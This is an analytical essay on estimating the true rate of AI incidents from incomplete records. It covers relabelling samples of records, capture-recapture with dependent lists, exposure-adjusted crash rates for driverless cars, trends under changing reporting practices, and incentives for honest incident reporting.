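To detect such habits, reviewers who don't know the original labels have to relabel a sample of the records. The sample must include records that the first classifier rejected, because reviewers who see only recorded incidents can find false alarms but not missed cases. Mengesha and colleagues included rejected records when they tested their program.

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 complaints, labels 500 as incidents and rejects 99,500. Reviewers re-code 250 of the incidents and confirm 200, which suggests that about 400 of the 500 are real. They also re-code 600 of the rejected complaints and find three incidents. At that rate of 0.5%, the developer missed about 500 incidents among all the rejected complaints, so the corrected total is roughly 900 instead of 500.

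This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three missed incidents. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,450. Finding none would not have ruled out missed incidents either. When reviewers find none in a random sample of *n* records, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 600 records that is 0.5%, which again allows for about 500 missed incidents.

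A larger sample would help, but one reviewer would need 500 hours to check 3,000 records at ten minutes each. It usually takes less time to split the rejected complaints first, for example by searching for words such as "hospital" or "overdose", and then sample a much larger share of the suspicious ones. The analyst then weights each group's results by the group's true size. The sample must still include some of the ordinary complaints, because the search terms will miss some incidents.

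Re-coding can change a count substantially even when the original reports were honest. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports that companies such as Waymo and Cruise had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They wanted to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but police records of human crashes leave out many minor bumps. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred.

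That left 736 crashes. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. They included a crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. The companies had followed NHTSA's rule, under which a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park could at the time count as a crash.

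Teoh and colleagues call this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. The method also covered only crashes that companies had reported, so it could remove cases from the count but not add any.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Capture–recapture, which researchers have used to estimate missing workplace injuries, can add cases. Suppose one source lists 120 AI incidents and another lists 90, with 30 on both lists. The second source therefore found a quarter of the first source's incidents. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, its 90 are a quarter of the total:

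total = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360

Together the two sources list 180 different incidents (120 + 90 − 30), so an estimated 180 went unrecorded.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor aren't independent, because both rely mainly on news and, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, probably share many sources. Incidents that make national headlines tend to reach both databases, while those that no journalist covers tend to reach neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent lists, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimated total is too low.

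Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, show how to test the effect of this problem. The strength of the link between two lists can be expressed as an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of being on the second list are for incidents on the first. Then:

unrecorded = odds ratio × (only on first list × only on second list) / on both lists

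In the example, 90 incidents are only on the first list, 60 are only on the second and 30 are on both.

| Odds ratio | Unrecorded incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (each list tends to miss what the other has) | 90 | 270 |
| 1 (independent) | 180 | 360 |
| 2.5 | 450 | 630 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,080 |

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had estimated 7,427 killings by police over eight years, assuming that its two lists were independent. But 26 states had relied solely on the media to find cases for one list, and victims prominent enough to attract reporters were probably more likely to be on the other list too. The odds ratio cannot be estimated from two lists alone, so Lum and Ball used estimates from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three or more lists to compare. If the American lists were linked to a similar degree, the total was about 10,000.

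The link between lists matters much less when one of them is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared official death records for 2015 with The Guardian's count of people killed by police, which the newspaper's staff had built from news reports. It found 599 deaths only in The Guardian's count, 36 only in the official records and 487 in both, and estimated that 44 were in neither. The strongest link that Lum and Ball had measured, an odds ratio of about 2.5, would raise that estimate to roughly 112. That would still be only 9% of all the deaths, because The Guardian had found nearly all of them.

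No AI database is likely to be that complete, because a police killing leaves a body and usually a local news story, while bad advice from a chatbot may leave no such evidence.

Missed matches push the estimate up instead. If an analyst missed 10 of the 30 shared incidents because the databases gave them different titles and dates, the estimate would rise from 360 to 540. Someone therefore has to compare the entries carefully, which takes days for a few hundred incidents and becomes impractical for many thousands.

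With at least three lists, analysts can estimate the links between them. But *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum and Ball worked, warns that this isn't always feasible. For AI, a third list would help most if it came from a source other than the news, such as poison control centres or a developer's complaints desk. Lawsuits are less useful because they generate news.

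The method can't count harms that no source could have detected. It estimates how many incidents are missing but not how serious they were. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) therefore treats the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them as separate unknowns. An analyst who assumed that unrecorded AI incidents were as severe as those in the news would probably overestimate the harm. Applications to AI are only beginning. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines when the method works for incomplete logs of AI agents, but uses only synthetic data.

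### Dividing by exposure

Even a complete incident count is a poor measure of risk until the analyst divides it by exposure. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes of automated vehicles in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

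The mileage is the less certain half of that calculation. Companies do not have to report it, and in 2026 NHTSA rejected a suggestion to require it, saying that its programme was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Mengesha and colleagues used running totals from an industry association, but these ended in May 2025. To cover the rest of the year, they took two milestones Waymo announced, 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, and assumed steady growth in between. They then scaled up Waymo's total to estimate mileage for the whole industry.

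For that step they needed Waymo's share of all automated miles, so they averaged a 49% figure based on mileage and a 68% figure that was Waymo's share of crash reports. But a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often as the others, and the calculation is supposed to measure how often cars crash. Using 49% alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles for 2025, and 68% alone would give 7.5. Both are below the 9.4 for 2024.

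The crash count also has a weakness, because NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule halfway through 2025. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, or 740 more than NHTSA recorded. The new rule seems unlikely to have removed that many in half a year. But if Waymo's share was 68%, the rule would have had to remove only about 270. That is easier to believe, because most of the earlier crashes in the IIHS study were minor and driverless cars seldom hit another vehicle, and NHTSA wanted to stop collecting reports of crashes like these.

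Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell. Their calculation allowed for an error of about 10% in the crash counts, which is too small to cover a rule change that removed 270 crashes from those counts. Harm per mile probably fell, but 91% is too confident. Comparing January to May of each year would avoid the rule change, but would require mileage for those months.

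An industry-wide rate can also hide large differences between companies. TechSpot reported nine crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or 18 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 34 per million miles. The article compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate look nine times as high. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS study, the robotaxis would have crashed about twice as often as people. The real ratio is probably between two and nine, since NHTSA's newer rule had already excluded some minor crashes from the count.

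IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million, which was 68% below the human rate in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, so a company could improve its overall rate just by driving more in easier cities. Waymo publishes a similar comparison. The IIHS study labels crashes independently but still relies on Waymo for the mileage.

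### Why a trend can be right when the level is wrong

Suppose a database records one in ten harmful events every year. If it lists 30 events in the first year and 60 in the second, the true numbers are 300 and 600. The database undercounts in both years but correctly shows that the number of events doubled. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

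The trend is misleading if reporting habits change. If the number of harmful events stays at 300 but the database begins to record one in five instead of one in ten, its count also rises from 30 to 60. A reader can't tell this from a real doubling by looking at the two counts. Better equipment alone can raise the number of reported car crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

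A steady number of false alarms also distorts a trend. If a filter finds every true case and adds 500 false ones each year, a doubling from 100 to 200 true cases appears as a rise from 600 to 700, or 17%. The analyst has to subtract the false alarms before comparing the years.

Late entries can create a false decline in the latest year, so the program that Mengesha and colleagues built waits three months after a period ends before counting that period's incidents. Three months may still be too short. They note that articles can appear months or even years after an incident.

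To see whether reporting habits have changed, an analyst can compare the overall trend with the trend in events that are hard to leave out, such as deaths, or re-code samples from both years under the same rules. If the analyst finds that the share of missed cases fell from 50% to 20%, at least part of the recorded increase comes from better reporting. Re-coding can't detect a change in how many events reached the records.

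### One set of records, four rates

An invented example lets us compare published incident rates with the true rate. Suppose people have one million conversations with a chatbot about their health. The chatbot's advice contributes to harm in 500 of them, and 40 of these cases end in death or a hospital stay. Four classifiers each publish a rate per million conversations.

| Classifier | What it counts | Published rate | Range | Reason for the range |
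|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Harm that its staff attribute to the chatbot | 150 | 150–250 | Staff left 100 cases undetermined |
| News database | Harm alleged in the press | 12 | 9–12 | Three entries may be duplicates |
| Strict regulator | Deaths and hospital stays | 25 | 25–35 | Ten cases are still under review |
| LLM judge | Any reply it considers harmful | 1,450 | 370–530 | In a sample of 300 flagged replies, reviewers confirmed 31% |

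The highest published rate is about 120 times the lowest, although all four cover the same conversations. The regulator's and developer's rates differ partly because they define an incident differently. The judge's rate is too high because 1,000 of its 1,450 flags are false alarms.

Only the judge's range contains the true rate of 500, partly by luck. The reviewers checked only flagged replies, so their range leaves out the 50 harmful conversations the judge missed. The developer's range covers the cases its staff were unsure about, but not the 250 or more they rejected or never saw. The regulator's upper limit of 35 is below the 40 serious cases because the developer never reported five of them. A published range usually covers only the doubts the classifier knows about, so a very incomplete count can have a narrow range. The news database, for example, has the narrowest range of the four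 and misses about 98% of the harm.

### Changing the incentives to record

Analysts would have less to correct if classifiers had better reasons to record incidents honestly. Aviation has the longest experience of protecting people who report their own mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. It generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report to it promptly. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, also runs a confidential reporting system.

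Such reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for calculating rates, because people choose whether to file them. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to report it if a controller noticed, because the protection is then more useful. If altitude reports double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or an airline may have reminded them to report.

Some aviation counts are nearly complete. The same paper cites an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence, and reporting one doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake. At least ten other reporting systems also supplement the main one. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Several independent channels can make a count of AI incidents more complete too, but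 a developer reporting on its own chatbot is much more like a pilot admitting a mistake than a pilot reporting a bird strike.

GovAI proposes legal protection for early and candid reports. If it covered regulators' fines, this protection might encourage companies to report break-ins by AI agents, since these incidents have few victims and companies mainly worry about the regulator. It would do less to encourage reports of self-harm involving chatbots, because developers also fear lawsuits from families such as the Raines. Extending the protection to lawsuits could produce more reports, but it would deprive the people harmed of evidence or compensation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests separate systems for learning and for accountability, since few existing systems achieve both.

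Proposals also differ on what should be mandatory. GovAI would include near misses. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would at first require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They worry that broad or ambiguous duties would discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. This is a sensible way to start, but the voluntary reports could not supply reliable rates. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that because US healthcare relied on voluntary reports, incidents were missed and the data could not be compared. They would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

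One proposal is to create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, similar to the boards that investigate transport accidents. Investigators can establish causes that a company might misjudge or prefer not to find. But they can examine only a few cases, so they would improve the labels on the worst incidents and leave most of the count unchanged. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve could do more to correct incident rates, because reviewers can't reclassify incidents using logs that no longer exist.

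Penalties for leaving out incidents seem to work for driverless cars. IIHS says companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because failing to do so would put their business at risk. NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Few outsiders see harmful chatbot conversations, so a regulator would have to look for omissions itself, for example by having reviewers reclassify a random sample of logs each year. Fines should depend on how many incidents the developer failed to record, because fining it for every incident would give it a reason to hide them.

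The most direct reform is to have someone other than the party that may be at fault assign the label. This doesn't require a new agency for every label. NHTSA's crash order already limits the judgement calls that companies have to make, and the agency rejected independent verification of their reports partly because it would cause delays. Companies supply the facts, and researchers such as those at IIHS can apply a stricter definition later. AI developers could similarly report every conversation that meets a simple test, such as a user saying they followed the chatbot's advice and needed medical treatment, and let outside reviewers judge causation. The reviewers would still depend on the developer to search its logs honestly, and they could have biases of their own.

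A successful reform will probably raise the recorded rate at first, even if the systems become safer. Critics could then claim that the reform failed. A regulator can guard against this by running the old and new rules side by side for a year and having reviewers apply the new rule to a sample of older records.
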